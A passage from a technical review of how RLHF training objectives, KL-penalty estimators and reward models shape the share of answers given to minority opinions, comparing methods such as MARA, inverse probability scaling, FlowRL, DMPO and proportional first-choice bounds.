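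These rewards have to be precise, because the target divides any error by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap turns the intended 80/20 split into about 92/8 or 60/40, depending on the direction of the error. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the gap can multiply the odds by about 22,000.

Choosing q for whole texts is harder. If q is proportional to exp r, the objective becomes β times the sum of the average reward and the entropy. This is Xiao and colleagues' preference matching objective, which produced unreadable text. A better choice sets the share of each opinion and keeps the reference policy's distribution over wordings within each opinion. The reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between an opinion's desired share and its share under the reference policy, and it is the same for every wording of that opinion. This avoids favouring opinions that have more wordings,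 but it requires a way to sort responses by opinion and an estimate of how many people hold each one. Someone who has survey shares can also fine-tune on them directly. The methods below don't need such shares because they derive their targets from the reward model or the reference policy.

### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues, who trace narrow output to the target distribution, propose a replacement called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold T on the reward and picks an anchor z, the response that the reference policy finds most likely among those that pass. The new reward is

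- r(y), if r(y) < T;
- r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)], if r(y) ≥ T.

A passing response gets a bonus for being unlikely under the reference policy, and the bonus exactly offsets the penalty. Every passing response has the same weight in the target distribution, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), while the others keep their usual weight.

With the 90/10 reference, β = 0.1 and a threshold that both answers pass, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.386. B's reward rises from 0 to 1.606, and the target distribution becomes 50/50, as it would for a population split 99/1. If the threshold lies between the two rewards, only A passes, the rewards stay the same, and B makes up about one response in ten million. MARA can therefore produce both answers, but not in proportion to how many people prefer each, and a small change in the threshold can decide whether the minority's answer appears at all.

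For tasks without a checkable answer, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. On a two-answer opinion question, this would usually exclude the minority's answer, B. If the threshold were the 80th percentile, B would meet it only when A made up less than about a fifth of the sampled answers.

MARA also depends on the reference probability of the whole response. At a perplexity of 6, each extra token lowers ln π_ref by about 1.8. At β = 0.1, a response 20 tokens longer than the anchor therefore gets about 3.6 extra reward, more than double the gap that represents an 80/20 split. The target is uniform over strings, so like the entropy objective, it favours opinions that can be worded in more ways.

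The wording problem does not arise in the test where Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2 at random, because every reply ending in 1 has a counterpart ending in 2. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split instead of settling on one number, and they still followed the required format. MARA helped under both directions of the KL penalty. The test favoured MARA, however, because the prompt asked for the uniform choice that MARA is designed to produce.

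In the chat experiment, which had no such symmetry, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from real conversations, then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a benchmark of creative questions. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of the answers. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that score each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

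| Training | Quality score | Distinct kinds of answer in ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the reverse KL version's gain in variety could be due to chance. The forward KL version did clearly better, but the comparison includes no forward KL run without MARA, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty. By the semantic measure, every trained model was less varied than the untrained one.

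### Probability in proportion to reward

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward in a different way, by dividing it by how often the policy currently gives the answer. The argument starts from a policy that follows the exact gradient of average reward. Each answer's logit, its log-probability before rescaling, then changes at the rate

p · (r − average reward),

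where p is the answer's current probability. If two answers are equally good, the more common one gains faster, becomes more common still, and pulls further ahead. The paper calls collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which is too strong. Once every answer the policy gives has the same reward, the bracket is zero and the loop stops. It runs only while some worse answers remain.

Inverse probability scaling replaces r with r/p and treats p as a constant when computing the gradient. The rate of change for answer i becomes

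r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so the policy comes to rest with probabilities proportional to rewards. The rule for p_i is the same one that gradient descent would follow to minimise the forward KL from that reward-proportional distribution.

The result depends on which number is used as the reward. With Bradley–Terry scores of 1.386 and 0, the policy chooses A every time. Adding 1 to both scores, which leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged, gives 70/30, and adding 10 gives 53/47. The method also fails when rewards are negative. Using exp r as the reward solves both problems. The rewards become 4 and 1, or a multiple of them if a constant is added to r, and the policy settles at 80/20 for any reference policy. A KL penalty then changes this only slightly. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, β = 0.1 and the 90/10 reference, the policy settles at about 81/19.

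Another advantage is that the method counts outcomes rather than strings. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always reached the first goal, while inverse probability scaling reached both about equally often. Tea and coffee would likewise get equal shares however many wordings each had. But for free text, somebody has to define the outcomes and classify every response.

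The algorithm estimates p from a small group of responses to the same prompt, often 16, which creates a problem for small minorities. In a group of 16, any answer that appears has an estimated probability of at least 1/16. If rewards equal the shares of people who hold each view, a view held by fewer than one person in 16 earns less than its rival every time it appears, and training eliminates it. The algorithm also raises any estimate below a floor to the floor, which keeps the updates stable. The best setting in the paper's tests used groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2. On a two-answer question, that setting would let a rare view recover only if more than about 18% of people held it.

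Those tests used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which models give as many different explanations of some data as they can. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with inverse probability scaling found 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid explanations on the three tasks, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. Every valid explanation earned the same reward, so these results again measure variety. A grid task with unequal rewards came closer to testing proportion. In two dimensions, the distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003 with the scaling and 0.028 with GRPO. In four dimensions, the improvement over GRPO was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

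### Fitting an explicit target

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects such as molecules or sentences step by step, so that each finished object appears in proportion to its reward. A common training method, trajectory balance, minimises the squared error

[ln Z + ln π(y) − s(y)]²,

where exp s(y) is the weight that response y should have and Z is the sum of these weights over all responses. If the error is zero everywhere, then π(y) = exp s(y) / Z. Setting s = r gives 80/20 in the running example, whatever the reference policy.

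Z is the sum of the weights of every possible text, which can't be computed exactly, so it has to be estimated. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network alongside the policy to predict ln Z from the prompt. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that network's output with random numbers and got an average accuracy of 36.19%, against 35.61% with the learned values. The learned version also made training unstable, with gradients above a million in 55 of 421 steps. *GFlowRL*'s own method estimates ln Z by averaging over the responses already sampled for each prompt, and training was stable on models of up to 235 billion parameters.

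Random numbers did no harm because, when the responses come from the current policy, adding a constant to the error leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it noisier. The same reasoning shows that these methods are close to ordinary RLHF. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average gradient of trajectory balance equals that of the reverse KL to the target, and a KL-penalised objective also minimises a reverse KL to its own target.

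The targets are also much the same. FlowRL's stated target is proportional to exp(κr), with κ = 15, but the version Zhu and colleagues trained multiplies this by π_ref, which gives the KL-penalty target with β = 1/15. GFlowRL's target has the same form.

FlowRL also divides the rewards in each group of sampled answers by their standard deviation, which removes the size of the preference. On a two-answer question, the normalised gap between A and B depends only on how many of each the group contains, so with the same counts, a 51/49 question gets the same gap as an 80/20 one. The gap is always about 2 or more, and FlowRL multiplies it by 15. This favours the answer with the higher reward by more than a trillion to one, even when each answer is a single token and the reference policy gives both equal probability. For longer answers, both methods divide log-probabilities by length, which exaggerates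 the split further, as in SimPO. Liu and colleagues describe the distortion as mild when responses have similar lengths, but the exponent is still multiplied by the length even when the lengths are equal.

Zhu and colleagues found that FlowRL improved on GRPO by an average of 10.0% on mathematics and produced more varied solutions. In later comparisons, however, FlowRL found fewer valid explanations than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks.

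*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the global Z. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), samples a group of responses and computes a softmax of their rewards, which requires only a sum over the group. It computes a second softmax from the policy's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two to the GRPO loss. At a temperature of 1, which is within the range that worked best, this added term alone gives 80/20 for one-token answers, but the GRPO term keeps pushing towards A. Longer answers again need a log-ratio multiplied by their length, so the paper's claim that the policy samples in proportion to exp r holds only for single tokens.

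DMPO changes the target distribution as well as the divergence. Li and colleagues present it as an approximation to the forward KL and attribute collapse to the reverse KL. But they also derive that the target of plain GRPO is a single best response, and fitting that target closely would produce collapse under any divergence.

DMPO was tested mainly on optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. When the problems were presented as images, its solutions reached 43.1% of the quality of a conventional solver's, against 38.4% for GRPO. The matching term on its own scored 38.5%, so it helped only in combination with reward maximisation. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training, so its better solutions are weak evidence that its output is more varied.

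### Filtering the reference policy

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) construct a target distribution by removing the reference policy's wrong answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. Z is then the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct, which is easy to estimate by sampling. With rewards of 1 and 0, this target is also the limit of the KL-penalty target as β approaches zero.

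If both A and B count as acceptable, filtering leaves a 90/10 reference policy at 90/10. The next table compares this with the other targets, using the same reference policy and one-token answers. Its last column shows which methods' results depend on the size of the majority.

| Method | A's share, people split 80/20 | A's share, people split 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.99999% | nearly 100% |
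| MARA, both answers pass | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling, reward exp r | 80% | 99% |
| Inverse probability scaling, reward r + 1, with r(B) = 0 | 70% | 85% |
| Trajectory balance with s = r | 80% | 99% |
| FlowRL as trained | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| DMPO, matching term only | 80% | 99% |
| Filtered reference policy, both answers pass | 90% | 90% |

The reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for any policy that has even a small chance of a wrong answer, so Kruszewski and colleagues train with the forward KL or with divergences between the two. In theorem-proving experiments, models trained with divergences near the forward KL proved the most theorems when they had 256 attempts, while those trained near the reverse KL were the most reliable on a single attempt.

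Dymetman shows the same trade-off in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates three-symbol sequences, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. It chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, it puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. Minimizing forward KL instead keeps it much closer to the filtered model's proportions, but only 39% of its output is valid, barely more than the 35% before training.

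The forward KL also needs samples from the target. Filtering is an easy way to get them: one draws answers from the reference policy, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes on the rest. A random filter could produce an 80/20 split in the same way. With a 90/10 reference policy, it would keep every B and four out of every nine As, so half of all answers would remain and 80% of those would be A. But if the reference policy gave B only once in 1,000 answers, the filter would have to discard 99.5% of them, and it could never supply a view that the reference policy does not express.

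## How the penalty is computed during training

Training follows a noisy estimate of its objective's gradient for a limited number of steps, whereas the formulas for the optimum assume that it follows the exact gradient until it can improve no further. Several widely used programs also estimate the gradient of a different penalty from the one their users intend.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

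The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. Training programs therefore sample responses from the policy and average a quantity that depends on w = π_ref(y)/π(y), the ratio of the response's two probabilities. The researcher John Schulman described three such quantities in a blog post, and most programs use one of them:

- k1 = −ln w
- k2 = ½ (ln w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − ln w

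Suppose the policy answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.193 nats. The ratio w, which is the reference policy's probability of the sampled answer divided by the policy's, is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B.

| Estimator | Value if A | Value if B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
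| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

k1 is correct on average, but its single-sample estimates are far off and can be negative. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero and cancels much of the noise, so k3 has the same average as k1 and about a third of the spread. k2 is slightly wrong on average. k3 looks best by these values, and it became the usual choice.

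### Reward or loss

Training uses the penalty's gradient, and an accurate estimate of the penalty's value can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response is sampled. Both effects change the average estimate, so the correct gradient includes both.

The older method subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. It treats the estimate as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the change in how often the model samples each response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which each token gets its own penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response. A second method, which GRPO made popular with k3 as the estimator, adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step, so this method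 captures only the change in the estimate itself.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient that results when a program differentiates each estimator as a loss. The next table applies both methods to the example and gives the average slope with respect to the log-odds of A, which should be 0.222. A positive slope pushes A's share back down towards its value under the reference policy.

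| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Differentiating k1 as a loss adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. Differentiating k2 gives the right slope, even though its value is biased. The 0.300 for k3 is the slope of the forward KL (Tang and Munos swap the names and call it the reverse KL). That slope comes entirely from the w − 1 term, which is included only to reduce noise. Doubling this term would double the penalty without changing the average value of k3.

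With k3 in the reward, the slope in this example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The two k3 entries add up to the correct slope, 0.222. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) confirms that putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the correct slope when the samples come from the current policy. Zhang and Ba get the same result by multiplying the estimate by a ratio that always equals 1 but whose derivative supplies the missing part of the slope.

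For a one-token answer, differentiating k3 as a loss therefore leads to the forward KL optimum. When β is small, this optimum gives a minority's preferences a far larger share of the answers than the intended optimum does. In a simulation with 100 options, Tang and Munos found that the policy approached the forward KL optimum and stayed away from the intended one.

Longer responses are harder to analyse. The program applies k3 at each token, after a prefix written by the current policy, whereas the forward KL between whole responses would use prefixes written by the reference policy. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so there is no formula for the optimum.

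Differentiating the penalty token by token also leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones. If the first word leads the policy into text that is unlikely under the reference model, that word is not penalized for it. Yao and colleagues restore this effect by penalizing each token for the log-ratios of all later tokens. With this correction, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.9% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest within 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% under the ordinary loss. Their 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the correction, scoring 41.1% compared with 46.5%. Zhang and Ba argue for leaving the effect out when responses are long and rewards are reliable, even though this departs from the stated objective.

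### How much the choice matters

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3 in each position, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. k1 in the loss made some runs unstable. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The other two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward, which has the correct slope, did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05 the relative improvements in accuracy were:

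| Model | Mathematics tests | Science tests outside the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These effects are sizeable for what looks like a coding detail, but they were measured on tasks with checkable answers, not on questions of opinion. Shah and colleagues also found that entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward, in the Qwen runs where they measured it, as one would expect if k3 in the loss behaves somewhat like a forward KL penalty. On opinion questions, the "incorrect" method, k3 in the loss, may well keep more probability on minority answers.

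In a similar mathematics experiment at β = 0.001, Tang and Munos saw little difference between using the correct gradient and putting k3 in the loss. They suggest that the policy had stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They also used the penalty to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models start much further apart, and the correct gradient reduced the divergence between them, while k3 in the loss barely reduced it.

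*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends putting k1 in the reward, but whether this works depends on the algorithm. When Yao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward with GRPO, training collapsed on all three of their models. For the comparison above, Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts an average from the rewards. GRPO also divides by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and this division cancels β, so a penalty meant to be tiny becomes the whole training signal for that group.

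The same division matters for disagreements between people because, as with FlowRL, it removes the size of the preference. With GRPO in groups of 16, k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the reward's pull towards A balances the penalty when B's share is about 1.3%, whether people split 51/49 or 99/1.

### Stopping early

Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping a run early cannot entirely remove the bias, because the target itself is biased. They add that early stopping appears to be one of OpenAI's approaches. Their argument has a gap, since a run can pass through an unbiased point on its way to a biased target.

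*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an idealised run in which each round solves a KL-penalised problem exactly and uses the solution as the next reference policy. After t rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference, r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. A single KL-penalised problem with the original reference and coefficient β/t has the same solution, so adding rounds has the same effect as reducing β.

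If the policy starts at 50/50, it matches the preference split on every question when t equals β, so stopping there removes the bias. From a 90/10 start, no stopping point gives 80/20, and from a 10/90 start, the policy reaches the correct splits for different questions at different times. Xiao and colleagues are right about real reference policies, which are uneven, but the biased target alone does not justify their conclusion.

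Ordinary policy gradient takes a slightly different path. Suppose the model starts at 50/50 on every question, there is no penalty, and training on one question does not affect the others. When the model's answers reach 80/20 on a question where people split 80/20, they are at 61.5/38.5 on a 60/40 question and 94/6 on a 99/1 question, which is a fairly close match. GRPO's normalisation removes this match because it makes the model's answers shift at the same speed on all two-answer questions, so they reach 80/20 on a 51/49 question at the same time as on the 80/20 question.

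Real runs can also get stuck. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, and exact policy gradient lowers that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This happens because a common, fairly good answer gains probability faster than a rarer, better one and displaces it. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, and a KL penalty weak enough to permit a good final policy does not prevent this. A run that stops before recovering may almost never produce an answer that most people prefer.

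### Clipping and entropy bonuses

PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the program sampled the batch, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Each new batch resets the starting value, so clipping limits how far the policy moves per batch but not in total. With a limit of 20%, B's share could fall from 50% to 40% in one batch and to one in a million after about 59 batches. Huang and colleagues find that clipping mainly limits the noise from large probability ratios.

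Some programs add a small bonus for entropy at each token. For a one-token answer, the bonus's weight adds to the entropy weight already in the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives two answers equal probability, a bonus of 0.01 reduces odds of about 1,000,000 to 1 to about 300,000 to 1. On longer answers, the bonus also spreads probability over different wordings, which does not necessarily make any opinion more likely.

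### Moving the reference policy

Updating the reference policy during training changes the target much more. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show that i rounds of exact training, each using the previous round's result as its reference, have the same optimum as training with a fixed reference and β/i. With β = 1 and a policy that starts evenly split, one round gives an 80/20 split, two give 94/6, and ten give million-to-one odds, the same as a fixed reference with β = 0.1.

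Their experiments show that we can infer little about a finite run from this equivalence. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used a large reward model in place of human judges, and measured how often it scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
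| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

No fixed β matched resets on the Pythia 1B model, so resets do more than weaken the penalty, which a smaller β would also do. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path of training, which leads to regions where small changes to the policy hardly alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

Huang and colleagues prove that resets with a strong penalty can avoid the plateaus described above if each round gets close enough to its optimum. *ARMOR* (2026), however, used the best model so far as the reference and found that the reverse KL was not enough to keep training both stable and improving, because a policy can collapse onto a few outputs that the reference already produces and still incur little penalty.

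Zhang and Ba's reference is a moving average of the policy's own parameters. In their simplified equations, under a steady push from the reward, the gap between the policy and the average settles at a constant while both keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it eventually goes. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that sampled the current batch, which is the shortest possible lag. In its small experiments with rare rewards, GRPO collapsed without this term, so a penalty can keep training stable even without a fixed reference.

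### What published recipes do

Recent training recipes differ on whether they include a KL term. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Shah and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as using k3 in the loss. They cite DAPO, an open training system, for the view that KL penalties should be dropped because they restrict exploration and use memory, and they note that the Prime-RL library seems to have removed its KL loss. ProRL keeps the penalty and resets the reference model. Huang and colleagues see little consistency even in which objective leading open models are trained to optimise.

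These choices mostly concern reasoning tasks, where a program checks the answer and there is less for a penalty to protect. In one of Shah and colleagues' own experiments, on predicting the behaviour of code, training without a penalty worked best. The penalty still helps when the reward is learned. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 52.8% with one, and the smallest model did not improve when trained without one. Penalizing the size of the gradient instead, with no KL term, worked better still, and the largest model won 59.2%. None of these teams chose its penalty to preserve a split in opinion.

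### What the formulas can predict

The table shows how much the optimum for one-token answers varies among programs that all fit the description "a KL penalty with β = 0.1". The reference policy starts at 50/50.

| Program | Share for a 20% minority | Share for a 49% minority |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.0001% | 40% |
| k3 in the loss | 3.5% | 40% |
| k1 in the loss | 0% | 0% |
| k3 in the loss, GRPO with groups of 16 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
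| k1 in the reward, ten rounds with resets | almost 0% | 1.8% |

Only the first row is the optimum of the stated objective. Knowing the estimator, its position, the normalisation and the reference schedule is often enough to work out which way further training will push a split, and which splits an idealised run will never reach. The share when a run stops also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and chance, and it can be far from the target, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two equally rewarded numbers. Sampling a finished model's answers and counting them is the only reliable way to learn how often it gives the minority's answer.

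## What pairwise comparisons can reveal about groups

When there are only two possible answers, a policy that matches its reward model misrepresents people only if the labellers differ from the population or make mistakes. When there are three or more, it can misrepresent them even with unlimited, error-free comparisons from labellers who match the population, because populations with very different preferences can produce the same pairwise votes.

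### The same votes from different populations

Suppose half of a population ranks three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Then every pair of answers splits the population 50/50. A second population, in which all six possible rankings are equally common, would also split 50/50 on every pair. But in the first population, half the people rank a first, half rank c first, and nobody ranks b first, while in the second, each answer is the first choice of a third of the people.

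A Bradley–Terry reward model fits both sets of votes perfectly by giving the three answers equal scores, and a policy that matches it gives each answer a third of the time. That is right for the second population, but in the first, b is nobody's favourite and the policy still gives it a third of the time. No method can get both populations right from these votes alone, because it has to produce the same policy for both. The probability that policy gives b will be off by about 17 percentage points or more for at least one of them.

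With two answers, the share of people who prefer A to B is also the share who rank A first. With three or more, inferring first choices from pairwise comparisons requires an assumption, such as the Plackett–Luce model, which the first population violates.

Asking people to pick the best of the three answers would tell the populations apart, and so would recording which comparisons came from the same person. Those records would show how many people prefer b to both a and c, which is b's first-choice share. This share is 0% in one population and 33% in the other. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings that contained this information, but lost it when they split the rankings into separate pairs for the reward model.

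### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's votes ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to another answer picked at random.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to r(i) to zero gives, for every answer i,

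Σ P(i over j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), with both sums over the other answers j.

The left side is the Borda count times a constant. The right side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so rewards and Borda counts must rank the answers in the same order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. The theorem also covers only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them.

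The Borda order can differ from what most people want. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, which makes a the Condorcet winner. But a's Borda count is 60%, while b's is 70%, because 40% of people prefer b to a and everyone prefers b to c. The fitted rewards are about 0 for a, 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c. A policy that matches them chooses a 38% of the time, b 51% and c 11%, although 60% of people rank a first and nobody prefers c to b. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the optimum chooses b about 95% of the time. Sharpening therefore helps an answer that only 40% rank first, whereas it normally helps the majority's favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this failure to choose a Condorcet winner among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda.

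The outcome also depends on which responses people compare. In the example, if a and b are equally common in the comparisons and c makes up less than a fifth of the responses, a gets the highest reward instead of b, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers and then calculated Borda rankings under different sampling rates. Changing the rates could reorder the options on 306 questions and replace the top option on 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

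In a question about buying an electric car, answered by 5,101 people, the Borda winner under uniform sampling was each political group's second or third choice. This result was calculated from estimated rewards, not measured on trained models. It still matters for RLHF because a language model usually writes the responses that people compare. If that model is also the reference policy, it influences the outcome through both the reward and the penalty, and changing the penalty does not remove its influence through the reward.

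Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives ten units to each of the other 20%. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda order does match the order by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, but that assumption fits careless labelling better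 than groups with different needs.

### Bounding each group's share

Pairwise votes do put limits on first-choice shares, however. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a group as all the people who share a first choice. Write w_i for the share of people who rank answer i first. All of them prefer i to every other answer, so w_i cannot exceed i's vote share in any of its pairings. The tightest such limit is

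u_i = the smallest value of P(i over j) among the other answers j.

Kim and colleagues then give each answer a probability proportional to its limit:

π(i) = u_i / Σ u_j.

With two answers and an 80/20 split, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2, so the policy is 80/20. Like preference matching RLHF, the method has no reference policy in its target. The table compares the two methods on three-answer populations, with shares in the order a/b/c.

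| Population | First choices | Matching the Bradley–Terry reward | Proportional to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half abc, half cba | 50/0/50 | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 |
| All six rankings equally common | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 |
| Two thirds abc, one third cba | 67/0/33 | 50/31/19 | 50/25/25 |
| One third each abc, bac and cab | 33/33/33 | 50/31/19 | 50/25/25 |
| 60% abc, 40% bca | 60/40/0 | 38/51/11 | 60/40/0 |

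The third and fourth populations, which Kim and colleagues use as their own example, also cast identical votes. In the last row, the new method is exactly right because the limits, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, add up to 1. The true shares must also add up to 1, so each share must equal its limit. The comparisons therefore determine the first-choice shares here, but the Bradley–Terry model does not recover them.

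When the limits add up to more than 1, the policy might not be proportional, but each group still gets at least 1/Σu_j of its proportional share because u_i is at least w_i. In the third and fourth rows, the limits sum to 4/3, so every group gets at least three quarters of its share. A developer can calculate this minimum from the votes without knowing the groups.

When there are many possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee a group more than a small part of its share. Suppose there are M answers and every pairwise vote splits 50/50. Any policy gives at least one answer a probability of 1/M or less. The votes are consistent with that answer being the first choice of half the people and the last choice of the other half. Its supporters' share would be a probability of 1/2, so they would get at most 2/M of their share. The limit is two thirds for three answers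 and one fifth for ten.

Free text makes M enormous and brings back the problem of counting strings. Suppose people split 80/20 between two views and choose at random between wordings of the same view. Each wording of the majority's view then has a limit of 0.5, because it ties with other wordings of that view, and each wording of the minority's view has a limit of 0.2. The majority's view gets 96% of the answers if it has ten wordings and the minority's has one, but 71% if each has ten.

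Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. The 80/20 question shows this, because always choosing A gives B's supporters no share at all. They offer a compromise that multiplies each u_i by exp(s·u_i), where s sets how strongly the policy favours well-supported answers. On the 80/20 question, A gets 80% at s = 0, 88% at s = 1 and 99.9% at s = 10. As s grows without limit, the probability of choosing the Condorcet winner, if there is one, approaches 100%.

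### Tests on films and language models

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings. They measured how often people preferred the policy's film to a random one. They also calculated a proportionality score by dividing the policy's probability of choosing each film by the share of people who ranked it first, then taking the smallest ratio. A score of 1 means the probabilities match the shares exactly, and 0 means the policy never chooses a film that some people ranked first.

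RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons and Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no rival can beat, won 77.1%. Both scored 0 for proportionality. The new method at s = 0 won 59.9% and scored 0.49, so every film got at least about half its proportional share. Raising s moved the method's results towards those of RLHF. However, the RLHF baseline had no KL penalty, and a policy that always picks one film is bound to score 0. A policy that matched the Bradley–Terry reward would have been a more informative comparison.

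The limits, u, averaged 0.19 across the 20 films, nearly four times the average first-choice share, which must be 0.05. Kim and colleagues consider an average of 0.19 reasonably tight. The limits sum to about 3.8, which guarantees each group only 26% of its share, though the actual result was much better.

The method was also harder to manipulate. When one group misreported its preferences to promote its favourite film, that film's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method at s = 1. In theory, at s = 0, a group with a 20% share cannot raise its favourite's probability above 60%, whatever it reports.

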